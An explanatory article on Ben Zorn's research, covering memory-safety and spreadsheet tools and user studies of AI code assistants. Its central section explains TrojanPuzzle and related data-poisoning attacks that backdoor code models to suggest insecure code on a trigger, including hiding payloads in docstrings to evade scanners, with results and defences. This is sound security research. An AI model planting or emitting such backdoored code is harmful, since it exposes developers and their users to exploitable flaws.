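# Ben Zorn on poisoning and reliability of AI code assistants

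## Ben Zorn's career and the basics of AI code assistants

Ben Zorn is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research who works on programming languages and on the reliability and security of software. By 2022 he had spent some fifteen years working on programs that fail or come under attack. Since then he has written about AI code assistants, nearly always with co-authors. These tools write code using a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Zorn and his colleagues have looked at attackers who plant bad examples in the code a model learns from, and at spreadsheet users who cannot easily tell whether a model's formula is right. They have also worked on software that calls a language model while it runs and can behave unpredictably as a result.

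### Career

Zorn earned a PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in December 1989 with a thesis that compared algorithms for garbage collection. A garbage collector is software that finds memory a running program no longer needs and recycles it. Without one, programmers must release memory themselves, and they make mistakes. If a program releases memory too early and keeps using it, it will read whatever has been stored there since.

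He joined the computer science faculty of the University of Colorado at Boulder in January 1990. According to *Vita* (Zorn, 2016), he was an Assistant Professor until July 1996 and an Associate Professor from that August. NITRD, the US government's programme for coordinating computing research, also dates his tenure and promotion to 1996. His Microsoft Research biography combines the two ranks, listing him as Associate Professor from 1990 to 1998.

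Zorn moved to Microsoft Research in August 1998. From January 2012 he co-managed its Research in Software Engineering (RiSE) group, which then had more than 30 researchers and developers. He has since left the management post and is now a Partner Researcher.

Zorn co-founded CRA-Industry, a committee of the Computing Research Association (CRA), to bring academic and industrial researchers together. He co-chaired it from 2020 to 2024, according to CRA's report on its 2025 board election. His Microsoft biography still lists him as co-chair, but it is out of date, and CRA-Industry has named Divesh Srivastava and Fatma Özcan as the new co-chairs. Zorn sits on CRA's board, and his term runs to June 2028.

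### Three earlier projects

*DieHard* (2006), which Zorn wrote with his frequent co-author Emery Berger of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, deals with the memory mistakes that garbage collection avoids. Programs in C and C++ manage memory by hand, and a bug can make them write past the end of an object or use memory they have already released. DieHard aims to keep such programs running correctly despite these bugs. It allocates memory from the heap, the area a program draws on as it runs. It makes the heap at least twice as large as the program needs and puts each object at a random spot, so a stray write will probably hit empty space and an object released too early will probably not be overwritten for a while. In a second mode, it runs several copies of the program at once, each with a different random layout, and requires them to agree before it passes on any output, since one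 bug is unlikely to do the same damage in every layout.

Random placement is faster than it sounds. If the heap is M times the size the program needs, at most 1/M of it is ever full, and a random search finds a free slot in 1/(1 − 1/M) tries on average, or two tries when M is 2. Berger and Zorn measured an average slowdown of 8% on a standard set of benchmark programs. A buggy version of the Squid web server that crashed on malformed input under two other memory managers ran correctly under DieHard. The bug is still there, and the protection is probabilistic. Novark and Berger (2011), in *DieHarder*, called the system the direct inspiration for the Fault-Tolerant Heap in Windows 7, though Berger was describing the influence of his own work.

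Three years later, *NOZZLE* (Ratanaworabhan, Livshits and Zorn, 2009) addressed a deliberate threat, an attack called heap spraying, in which a web page's script fills the browser's memory with copies of malicious code. The attacker then uses a browser bug to make the program jump to an unpredictable address, and with enough copies in memory, the jump is likely to land on one. NOZZLE treats each object in the heap as machine code and traces where execution would go from every possible starting point. An object is suspicious if nearly all those paths end in the same place, because an attacker needs every landing spot to lead to the harmful code.

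That test alone gave false alarms 10% of the time, far too often for a tool that stops the browser. So the team also measured what share of the whole heap consisted of suspicious objects, and raised the alarm only when that share was large. Chang reported in *Nozzle*, a Microsoft feature on the project, that the tool caught all 12 published attacks and all 2,000 that the researchers had built themselves, with no false alarms on 150 popular websites. The 2,000 are weaker evidence, since the researchers knew what the detector looked for when they built them. Checking every object slowed programs by a factor of 2 to 14, while checking one in twenty slowed them by 5 to 10%. When presenting the work at a conference, the researchers showed a picture of a kitten with an attack hidden in the image file's comment field, to illustrate that any data can carry one.

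The third project came out of Zorn's interest in spreadsheets. In a Microsoft Research podcast, *How Programming Languages Quietly Run the World with Dr. Ben Zorn* (2018), he argued that spreadsheets are "by numbers" the most important programming language in the world, because they have hundreds of millions of users. This assumes that typing a formula counts as programming. Zorn argued that it does, because a spreadsheet holds data, computation and presentation together, and can have bugs like any other program. His example was the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader who lost billions of dollars after a spreadsheet error made an investment look less volatile than it was. Zorn spoke of a stock, but the trades were in credit derivatives, and JPMorgan's own inquiry in 2013 blamed managers as well as the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet error was in a formula that divided by the sum of two rates when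 its author had meant to divide by their average, which roughly halved the result.

ExceLint, which Daniel Barowy, Berger and Zorn published in 2018, searches Excel files for formula errors. People tend to fill a rectangular block of a spreadsheet with one formula, whose cell references shift from cell to cell. ExceLint compares formulas by the relative positions of the cells they refer to, groups matching neighbours into rectangles, and flags a formula that breaks up a rectangle if changing it would make the layout more regular. In a row of totals that each add up rows 2 to 10, it would flag one that stops at row 9. ExceLint uses no information about what a spreadsheet is for, which makes it widely usable but also means it misses a mistake copied into every cell of a block, because the pattern is unbroken.

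### Static analysis and proof

ExceLint is a static analysis, a check that examines a program's text for faults without running it, so it never recalculates the spreadsheet. A static security scanner might follow a web visitor's input through the code and warn if it reaches a database command unchecked. Testing runs the program and shows only what happens on the inputs someone tried. Static analysis can cover situations nobody thought to test, but it relies on an approximation of the program's behavior, so it raises some false alarms. Most practical tools also miss real faults, especially ones they have no rule for.

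Mathematical proof is a more demanding form of the same approach. On the podcast Zorn described Everest, a project in which RiSE researchers and others were rebuilding the software behind secure web connections and proving that it has certain properties. These included that the code never misuses memory, the kind of fault behind the notorious Heartbleed hole in the widely used OpenSSL library, and that no eavesdropper can read the messages. Everest relies on Z3, a program that takes a set of constraints, such as x > 3, y > 2 and x + y < 53, and either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that none exist. A verifier can use Z3 to search for values that would break a desired property; if there are none, the property holds. For real software this involves hundreds of thousands of connected formulas. A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, and Zorn, who first called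 such software "fully verified", corrected himself to say that it was verified for important properties.

### How a code-suggestion model works

All of these methods start from code that a person wrote on purpose. Years before AI assistants were common, Zorn noted on the podcast that building a system from examples takes different skills from writing its code, and changes who can do it. A code-suggestion model, which proposes code based on what is already in a programmer's file, gets its behaviour from examples.

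Its developers begin with pre-training. They collect a very large body of text, including public code from sites such as GitHub, and split it into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the training text, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the model's probability for that token given all the tokens before it.

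That formula doesn't account for whether the code is correct or safe. If thousands of public projects handle passwords badly, a model trained this way learns to handle them badly too. Developers now follow this with training that rewards code for passing tests, which helps with correctness, but test suites rarely cover security well.

Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A company might fine-tune a model on its own code so that the suggestions follow the company's libraries and habits. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training, so many more organisations can do it. Because the dataset is smaller, each file in it can have more influence on the result.

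In use, the model works from a prompt, which for code suggestion is the code and comments written so far. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022), including Zorn, illustrated this with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that runs inside a programmer's editor. Copilot wrote the body of a function from a comment describing what the function should do. The tool usually picks each token partly at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different code when used again.

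Data poisoning exploits a model's dependence on the examples it learns from. The attacker publishes files containing crafted examples where people who assemble training data are likely to collect them, and needs no access to the model or the victim's computer. Each example pairs a trigger context, which is a certain kind of programming situation, with a payload, which is a piece of insecure code. For example, the trigger context might be a program that encrypts customer records, and the payload might be an obsolete form of encryption. A model trained on enough such files may suggest the weak encryption whenever a programmer reaches that situation but behave normally everywhere else, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

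An obvious defence is to run static analysis over the training files and discard any that contain known insecure code. This works only if the analysis can find the payload, and the TrojanPuzzle paper, which Zorn co-wrote, describes attacks that hide it.

### From suggestions to agents

In 2022 a typical assistant offered a few lines of code or one function, which the programmer immediately accepted or rejected. Much of the newer work uses agents, in which a language model plans a task, calls other software such as compilers and test tools, looks at the results and continues until the task is done. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) give the example of a coding agent that starts several sub-agents to reorganise related parts of a code base, each reading and changing files in its own order.

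Agents can now write whole programs that do well in reliability tests. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used an agent workflow to produce new versions of existing utility programs and compared them with the latest versions by human programmers. They used fuzz testing, which runs a program on random or mutated input to see whether it fails. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the human ones and often more so, though their quality depended heavily on the prompts and on how the person directing the work responded to the agent. Fuzz testing is suited to finding accidental faults, but a program that uses the obsolete encryption from the example above could still pass.

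In *The Future of Programming in the Age of Large Language Models*, Guha and Zorn (2025) draw on roundtable discussions with experts to argue that language models make it more important for people to be able to read, test and debug code. With an agent, there is also much more to check than the code. Barke and Murali point out that an agent's behaviour depends on its prompts, tools and stored memories, and that it may rewrite some of these while it runs, so a static check made beforehand may no longer apply to the running system. They want to combine such checks with monitoring during the run, but this still requires the right rules. For example, an agent required to answer each email it reads from a certain sender could read the email, leak a password and then send the reply without breaking the rule. Barke and Murali suggest listing the actions the agent may take and blocking everything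 else.

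## TrojanPuzzle and the poisoning of code-suggestion models

In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2024) asked whether filtering known insecure code out of the training files stops data poisoning, and built two attacks that get past such a filter. Zorn was one of ten authors. Hojjat Aghakhani, Christopher Kruegel and Giovanni Vigna were at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and David Evans was at the University of Virginia. Wei Dai, Andre Manoel, Xavier Fernandes, Anant Kharkar and Robert Sim worked with Zorn at Microsoft, where Aghakhani did part of the research as an intern. The team posted a first version, *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), in January of that year and published the final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024.

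The attacker in their scenario controls some of the public code that goes into fine-tuning, and wants a stranger to release software with a particular weakness in it. Later, a programmer accepts the model's suggestions with little checking. (Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in text that a finished model reads.)

The assumption about careless programmers matters a lot, and *TrojanPuzzle* supports it by citing an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote more security flaws than people without one. The assumption that an attacker could get files into the training data is easier to believe. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) notes that developers often choose training code by its popularity on GitHub, which is easy to inflate. About 600 stars, GitHub's version of likes, were enough to put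 a project among the 5,000 most popular in Python.

### Three ways to plant the payload

Schuster and colleagues had already poisoned two autocompletion systems, one based on the language model GPT-2 and one called Pythia, which Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor. One of their payloads was a weak encryption setting that turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext, which lets an eavesdropper spot repetitions. The GPT-2 system never ranked this setting first before the poisoning, but did so in every test case afterwards. The setting never became Pythia's top suggestion, but another payload, an outdated version of a protocol for secure connections, often did.

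Aghakhani and colleagues adapted this attack as their baseline and called it SIMPLE. The poisoned files contain the payload as ordinary code in the trigger context, and the model learns to suggest the payload in that context. Static analysis detects such files well. The scanner Semgrep already had a rule for one of the payloads, and it flagged every file that SIMPLE had poisoned with that payload.

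COVERT puts the poisoned example in a docstring, a block of text that explains the code in a Python file. Scanners usually skip docstrings because the computer doesn't execute them. But a language model in training learns to predict docstrings in the same way as code, and what it learns from one carries over to the other. The whole payload is still in the file, however, so a plain text search would find it.

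TrojanPuzzle, the third attack, also uses docstrings but leaves out the part of the payload that would reveal it. The poisoned files train the model to copy a word from one place in a file to another. Suppose, for example, that a model trains on letters that open with "To our friends in Oslo" and close with "Warm wishes to everyone in Oslo", and on others that do the same with Lima or Cairo. If a new letter opens with "To our friends in Quito", the model will probably close it with "Warm wishes to everyone in Quito", even though a search of the training letters for "Quito" would find nothing. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are good at this kind of copying because their attention layers weigh earlier words by their relevance to the next one.

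The copying only works if the programmer's own file already contains the missing word. For three of the four weaknesses the team tested, between 88% and 98% of the relevant files did. For the fourth, 37% did. The symposium's reviewers were concerned that this requirement limits which weaknesses TrojanPuzzle can produce. They had asked for an example involving improper input validation, which the authors could not provide. The authors accepted that the attack is limited in this way, but said the example was missing because they tested only on real code and had found none that suited this weakness.

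### How often the attacks worked

The team attacked two versions of CodeGen, a family of models from the software company Salesforce. One has 350 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the other has 2.7 billion. They fine-tuned each on 80,000 Python files from GitHub, of which 160, or 0.2%, were poisoned. They tried four weaknesses:

- cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser
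- path traversal, where a request reaches files outside the folder meant for sharing
- unsafe deserialisation, where loading stored data can set off commands hidden in it
- SQL injection, where a visitor's input changes a database query

For each weakness, the team took 40 real files that the model had not trained on, cut each one off just before the original programmer's secure code, and let the model continue. Their main measure was attack@10, the share of these prompts for which at least one of the first ten suggestions contained the payload. Other insecure code did not count, which makes the measure strict, but the team sampled at three levels of randomness and reported the best result, which favors the attack.

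These are the attack@10 rates, averaged over the four weaknesses and over one, two and three passes through the training data:

| Model and training set | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M parameters, 160 poisoned files in 80,000 | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| 350M parameters, 160 poisoned files in 160,000 | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.0% |
| 2.7B parameters, 160 poisoned files in 80,000 | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |

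Hiding the payload in docstrings barely reduced the attack's success rate. Hiding part of the payload entirely cut the rate by about half, and the reviewers listed this limited success as their second concern.

Some of the insecure suggestions would have appeared without any attack. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model produced the payload for 12.5% of the path traversal prompts, 2.5% of the SQL injection prompts, and none of the others. The average was 3.75%, so TrojanPuzzle added roughly 17 percentage points. A model fine-tuned on clean files would have been a better comparison, since fine-tuning alone can change how often a model writes insecure code.

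Requiring only one bad suggestion in ten is also a lenient test of success. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a 20% success rate would mean that each suggestion had about a 2% chance of containing the payload (solving 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.2 for p). The prompts were not equally susceptible, so the true average was probably higher, but most of the poisoned model's suggestions may still not have contained it.

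The attacks did best where the payload was already fairly common in the 18,310 repositories that the team had downloaded. The two trials with the highest success rates used the path traversal payload, which appeared 504 times, and the deserialisation payload, which appeared 87 times. The cross-site scripting payload appeared only seven times, and all three attacks did poorly with it, so it seems to be easier to strengthen a model's existing tendency to suggest insecure code than to create a new one.

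A routine quality check would not have exposed the poisoning. The poisoned models predicted ordinary Python code as well as the clean ones. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the small poisoned models scored slightly worse than a clean fine-tuned model and the large ones slightly better.

The models were also weak by current standards. Fine-tuned versions of the smaller one solved about 5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and nobody would use such an assistant today. A programmer in 2022 might look through several suggestions, while an agent now often writes only one version, so the attack's success rate per suggestion matters more than attack@10. However, an agent can also write a lot of code before anyone reads it.

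### The number of poisoned files

In the table's second row, the team doubled the training set but kept the same 160 poisoned files, which halved their share to 0.1%. SIMPLE and COVERT lost about six points, and TrojanPuzzle hardly changed. For path traversal, the team enlarged the training set to 240,000 files, and TrojanPuzzle's best result was still 55%. The team points out that large language models can memorise rare items in their training data. The model still trains on all 160 poisoned files, however many clean ones are added.

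Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

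They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger phrase. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

So a larger training set offers much less protection than one might expect. But Souly and colleagues did not test insecure code, so 250 can't be taken as a threshold for it. They used fixed trigger phrases that clean text would not contain, whereas a clean code file may well contain TrojanPuzzle's trigger context with secure code in it, which could counteract the poison. They also did not check whether their attacks survive the further training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant, and in one of their experiments extra training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Aghakhani and colleagues did not look for a minimum number of files and always used 160, made from ten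 originals.

### Cleaning the data and repairing the model

Aghakhani and colleagues say that a defender who knows the trigger or the payload can filter out even TrojanPuzzle's files by searching for the parts it leaves visible. Their attacks are a problem for defenders who know neither. These defenders could still look for near-duplicates, since each of the ten originals produced 16 nearly identical files, and many developers already remove near-duplicates from training data. Aghakhani and colleagues reply that an attacker could make the copies less alike, but they did not test how well this would work.

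Another approach looks for training files that produce unusual activity inside the model. Schuster and colleagues tried two such detectors and gave them an unrealistic advantage by letting them use the attacker's own files as examples. Even so, the detectors wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of the clean files. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested the same two methods, along with Semgrep, on a poisoning attack that swaps secure code for insecure code without special trigger words, and found none of the three reliable. Improta used three small models and a dataset of 1,610 examples, so the result is weak evidence about large systems. But Semgrep did badly even though the insecure code was not hidden, which suggests that filtering has gaps even when attackers don't conceal their code.

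If developers can't find the poison in the data, they can try to repair the model. Fine-pruning removes neurons (the network's small computing units) that are mostly inactive on clean code, then trains the model further on clean code. The team tried it on the smaller model for path traversal. After ten passes of retraining, TrojanPuzzle's attack@10 had fallen from 55% to 25%, and SIMPLE's from 80% to 55%. The repaired models also became slightly worse at programming.

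Pruning may account for little of the improvement. When the team kept training on the poisoned data for ten passes with no defence, TrojanPuzzle fell to 17.5%. Fine-pruning also needs a set of files known to be clean, which is hard to get if poison is hard to detect. When the team put ten poisoned files among the 10,000 used for the repair, TrojanPuzzle was back at 55% after three passes, compared with 37.5% when the repair files were clean.

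*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) repeated the TrojanPuzzle attack on a CodeGen model with 6 billion parameters and tried prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs to steer the model without changing the model itself. Prompt tuning removed all the cross-site scripting and deserialisation flaws, but not the path traversal or SQL injection ones. The test used only nine prompts per weakness.

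### Checking the finished code

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, argued that COVERT and TrojanPuzzle have two weaknesses. Developers can strip comments and docstrings from the training files, which leaves the model nothing to learn the payload from. However well the training data hides the payload, the model also has to write it out in full for the attack to succeed, and an ordinary scanner can then catch it.

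The first remedy has a drawback. Comments and docstrings help a model connect a description with the code that implements it, and programmers rely on that connection when they ask for code in plain English.

The second objection is harder to answer. Aghakhani and colleagues deliberately left checks on finished code out of their study. They argued that an attacker can make a model suggest any code, including secure code. In their example, a cloud company poisons a model to recommend its own libraries over a competitor's, which a security scanner wouldn't flag. This is a good reason to want defences against poisoning itself, but all four of their experiments used insecure code of a known type. Yan, Arora and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2024 paper, judged ordinary static analysis sufficient to recognise the output of SIMPLE, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle in *Detecting Data Poisoning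 in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). A programmer who scans every suggestion therefore has a good defence against the attacks as tested, without needing to know where the training data came from.

### Scanning the model

The 2026 paper also presents CodeScan, a tool for testing a model before anyone uses it, without access to the training data or the model's internals. The tester picks a weakness and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete securely. CodeScan adds the same possible next token to each program, lets the model continue, and repeats this with other tokens. A poisoned model that gets the first token of its payload tends to write the rest, so the same code structure appears repeatedly. A second language model then judges whether that structure is insecure.

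The researchers rebuilt SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and a newer attack on models with 7 billion parameters. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and 2 of 27 clean ones, taking about an hour per model on average. It reconstructed the payload incorrectly for two models, mainly because TrojanPuzzle copies a word that the test programs did not contain. The researchers poisoned 1 to 5% of the training files, many times the share that Aghakhani and colleagues used. In a separate test of SIMPLE on one model, with shares down to about 0.2%, CodeScan recovered the payload even when the attack rarely worked.

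Other scanners try to find the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards such a scanner for models whose parameters are public. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's method detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It was less reliable on six models poisoned to write insecure code, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

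TrojanPuzzle's trigger is a programming situation that no single phrase defines. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour depends on the task rather than on particular words. The scanner found no trigger in any of them, and its typical suspicion score was slightly higher for the clean models. CodeScan looks for the payload instead, but the tester has to name the weakness in advance, so it would not detect a model that favours one company's libraries.

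## How people program with AI and check its output, in code and in spreadsheets

A poisoned suggestion does harm only if a programmer accepts it, so it matters how carefully people check what an assistant writes. Zorn and five colleagues addressed this subject before the TrojanPuzzle work appeared, in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon et al., 2022). They reviewed the published studies of AI assistants and what professional programmers had written about the tools on blogs and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with developers.

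Lab studies and programmers' online accounts differed on whether the tools save time. Vaithilingam and colleagues, for example, had 24 people try both GitHub Copilot and ordinary autocomplete. With Copilot, they failed to finish tasks more often and were not significantly faster, yet 19 of the 24 preferred it. Many programmers writing online said the tools saved them a lot of time, especially on repetitive code. They were not a representative sample, but they had used the tools for much longer than a lab session allows.

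Both kinds of evidence showed that checking had become the slow part of the work. One developer spent a long time looking for a bug because Copilot had written `accessTokenSecret` instead of `accessSecret`. People rarely make that kind of mistake, so a programmer's sense of where bugs usually occur is less useful. Some programmers coped by accepting only single-line suggestions, or by turning off automatic suggestions and requesting them when wanted.

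### Search, compilation and pair programming

Sarkar and colleagues compared AI assistance with three older ways of working and found that it matches none of them. As with a web search, the programmer types a request, gets several imperfect results and has to adapt one. But a search also shows where the code came from and what other people said about it, whereas the assistants of 2022 gave only the code.

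Programmers seldom need to read the machine instructions a compiler produces from their code, because the translation is almost always correct and comes out the same each time. One could see a prompt as a still higher-level language that a model translates into code, but this translation may be wrong and may differ on the next attempt, and the programmer gets no error message identifying what was wrong with the prompt.

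GitHub advertised Copilot as an "AI pair programmer". In pair programming, one person types while the other thinks about the overall design. With Copilot, the human was meant to think about the design but still had to check the code line by line. Research on human pairs also suggests that much of the benefit comes from having to explain decisions aloud and from staying focused out of respect for the other person's time, neither of which an assistant provides.

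Sarkar and colleagues discussed reliability and security only briefly. They noted that the usual benchmarks only check whether a function passes some tests. Because models learn insecure patterns from public code, they suggested scanning new code with existing security tools, removing poor-quality projects from the training data, and fine-tuning models to avoid known insecure patterns. They left open whether people would rely on the tools too much.

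### An experiment on misplaced trust

Three months later, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, reported an experiment on this question. They gave 47 people the same programming tasks. A random 33 had an assistant that ran on Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot, and the other 14 did not. Everyone could search the web. The researchers then graded the answers, and these are the shares they judged secure on four of the tasks:

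| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

On a fifth task, formatting a number in the language C, there was no large difference.

People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, for every task. Within that group, those who trusted the assistant most tended to do worst. On the folder task, trust averaged 4.0 among those with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure answers.

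The evidence for less secure code is weaker than the table suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each one counts for 7 percentage points. Once the researchers adjusted for experience and for the number of comparisons, no single task showed a significant difference. The combined result for all tasks narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056). About 85% of the participants were students, and Codex is long out of date. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs. That experiment used C, and Perry and colleagues also found no clear effect in C.

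### Programming without reading the code

In February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described "vibe coding", in which he accepted every change an AI tool made without reading it and pasted error messages back in until the program worked. Sarkar, this time without Zorn, then studied what people who say they are vibe coding actually do. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, found 35 videos of such sessions and analysed five in detail, about eight and a half hours in all.

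The programmers in these videos still checked the model's code by skimming it and running the program, and they edited by hand when prompting failed. They used their expertise to choose what to tell the model, judge its code quickly and decide when to take over. However, all of them could already program, and they were working in front of an audience.

Other studies suggest that people read less code than they used to. The vibe coders in *Good Vibrations?* (2025) often asked the AI about a program when a programmer would traditionally have read the code. Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compared their work with and without AI. The biggest change they reported was searching documentation and forums less, which some Copilot users had already reported in 2022. They also used debuggers less, felt less in control of the design and more often lost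 track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs.

The comparison with a compiler fits better than it did in 2022, because some people now work on the prompt and don't read the code. But the translation from prompt to code is still unreliable, and running the program is a poor way to find security flaws. One participant in Perry's study tested the assistant's message-signing code, saw it pass and submitted an insecure answer.

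Newer assistants can also feel more like a partner. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared an assistant that waits for a prompt with two that step in unasked. Participants rated how much each felt like a tool, and the one that waits scored 5.67, against 3.61 and 4.17 for the others. But the newer assistants don't necessarily make programmers explain their decisions, and much of the benefit of a human partner seems to come from that.

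### Turning code back into plain language

All of this assumes that the programmer can read the code if necessary, but many end-user programmers, such as accountants or scientists who use spreadsheets for their own work, cannot. Sarkar and colleagues drew on a study by Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues of 20 data analysts using GridBook, a spreadsheet that turns plain English into formulas. The analysts mostly judged a formula by glancing at its result, and they found the formulas hard to understand even when they knew the formula language.

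They also struggled to phrase their requests. An estate agent might ask for "the largest house" when the model needs "the house with the maximum constructed area". Sarkar and colleagues called this problem fuzzy abstraction matching. A model produces something for almost any wording, so users get little sense of which wordings work.

For *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023), Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, including Zorn, built an Excel add-in that uses Codex to turn a user's typed request into Python code. The add-in runs the code and puts the result in the sheet. Instead of showing the user the code, it translates the code back into short English steps, worded the way a request to the model should be. The user can edit a step and run the request again.

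Suppose a spreadsheet has columns for first, middle and last names, and the user asks for a column of initials. The model writes code that uses only the first and last names. The add-in then shows two steps: create a column called "Initials", and fill it with the first character of "First Name" plus the first character of "Last Name". The user notices that the middle name is missing, adds it to the second step and runs the request again, which changes Christopher Michael Fleming's initials from CF to CMF.

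An ordinary program, rather than a language model, translates the code back into English. It analyses the code's structure, works out what kind of data each part handles and fills in prepared phrases. It needs to know the kind of data because Python uses square brackets both to pick a column from a table and to pick a character from a word. The steps therefore describe the code that ran. They are less dependable as instructions. When the team fed them back to Codex unchanged, the new code gave the same output about 85% of the time.

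The team tested the add-in on 24 people. Half saw the translated steps, and the other half used a version that encouraged them to break the task into steps themselves and specify the type of result they wanted. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts.

The two groups did recover from errors differently. One task was to find houses that met three conditions, and the model often handled only one or two of them. People who saw the steps could tell that the answer was partly right and build on it, while the others were more likely to discard it. Another task was to find how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. One participant saw from the steps that the model had looked at the host city instead of the winner.

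People who saw the steps said they trusted the results more, but Perry's experiment is a reason not to count greater trust as a benefit in itself. The spreadsheet study used tables of only 20 to 30 rows, so users could still check the results by eye, and 14 of its 24 participants were at least moderately experienced programmers.

### Breaking a column into steps

A description can match what the user wants even when there is an error. In the initials example, William Smith has no middle name, so the code tries to take the first character of an empty cell and gets an error value. It then combines that value with the other initials, which gives another error. His initials come out blank, although the steps look right.

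This example comes from *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which Zorn co-wrote. The paper's tool, ColDeco, shows what the code does to the data. It labels each value in a row, including intermediate results, as, for instance, empty, an error or a positive number. It then groups rows with the same labels and shows one row from each group. In a sheet of eleven people, the user would see one group of nine with correct initials and one group of two with none.

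To find the cause, the user can split the column into helper columns, which hold the intermediate results:

| First name | Middle name | Last name | First and middle initials | Last initial | Initials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher | Michael | Fleming | CM | F | CMF |
| William | | Smith | error | S | error |

The last initial is fine, so the problem must be in the other helper column. Splitting that column again shows that the middle initial causes the error. ColDeco does not repair the code, but the user now knows to ask for a version that skips missing middle names.

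The team gave 24 people four tasks, with up to seven minutes for each, and asked them to judge whether the generated column was correct. Each person had helper columns for two of the tasks. When the code was right, participants said so in 43 of 48 attempts. When it was wrong for a few rows, they gave the right verdict in only 20 of 48 attempts, the wrong one in 12, and ran out of time in 16.

The team attributed the difference to time pressure, and the tasks with faulty code were also more complex. But someone who approved everything would have scored perfectly on the correct code, so the result for the faulty code is a better measure of how well people can check code with ColDeco.

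Helper columns made no measurable difference. In a task about TV shows, six of 12 people gave the wrong verdict with them and three of 12 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bug was in the last branch of a chain of conditions, and users had to split the column four times to reach it. Participants still rated helper columns 4.5 out of 5. Most participants were experienced programmers, so the study provides little evidence about people who can't code at all.

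### Choosing which rows the model sees

The error with the middle names might not have happened if the model had seen William Smith's row before it wrote the code. But a large table may not fit in a prompt, and sending all of it can be expensive. *Solving Data-centric Tasks using Large Language Models* (Barke, Poelitz and colleagues, again including Zorn, 2024) examines which rows to include.

Their method uses an existing tool to find the text patterns in each column, such as names with zero, one or two middle names. It groups the entries by pattern and picks a row from each of the largest groups. If there are several columns, it picks rows one at a time so that together they cover the patterns of as many entries as possible.

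To test this, the team collected 201 tasks from popular questions about Excel formulas on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. The request alone was enough to write the code for 126 of them. Another 44 also needed the data, for example to see how the dates were written, and 31 needed outside knowledge as well, such as the dates of US holidays. Even a single row of data helped OpenAI's GPT-4 on all three kinds of task.

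For the main test, they took the 44 tasks that needed data and expanded each table to 1,000 rows. Seventeen of these had at least three patterns, so the choice of rows to give the model should matter. Ten representative rows worked best, beating ten random rows by 6%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts was correct was still only 32%. When they gave GPT-4 the whole table, its success rate on a single attempt was still just 20% to 32%, depending on the order of the rows.

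GPT-4 is now an old model, and an agent can run code to look through a table itself, so choosing the rows in advance probably matters less. But the agent still has to notice the unusual rows.

### Co-audit and its limits

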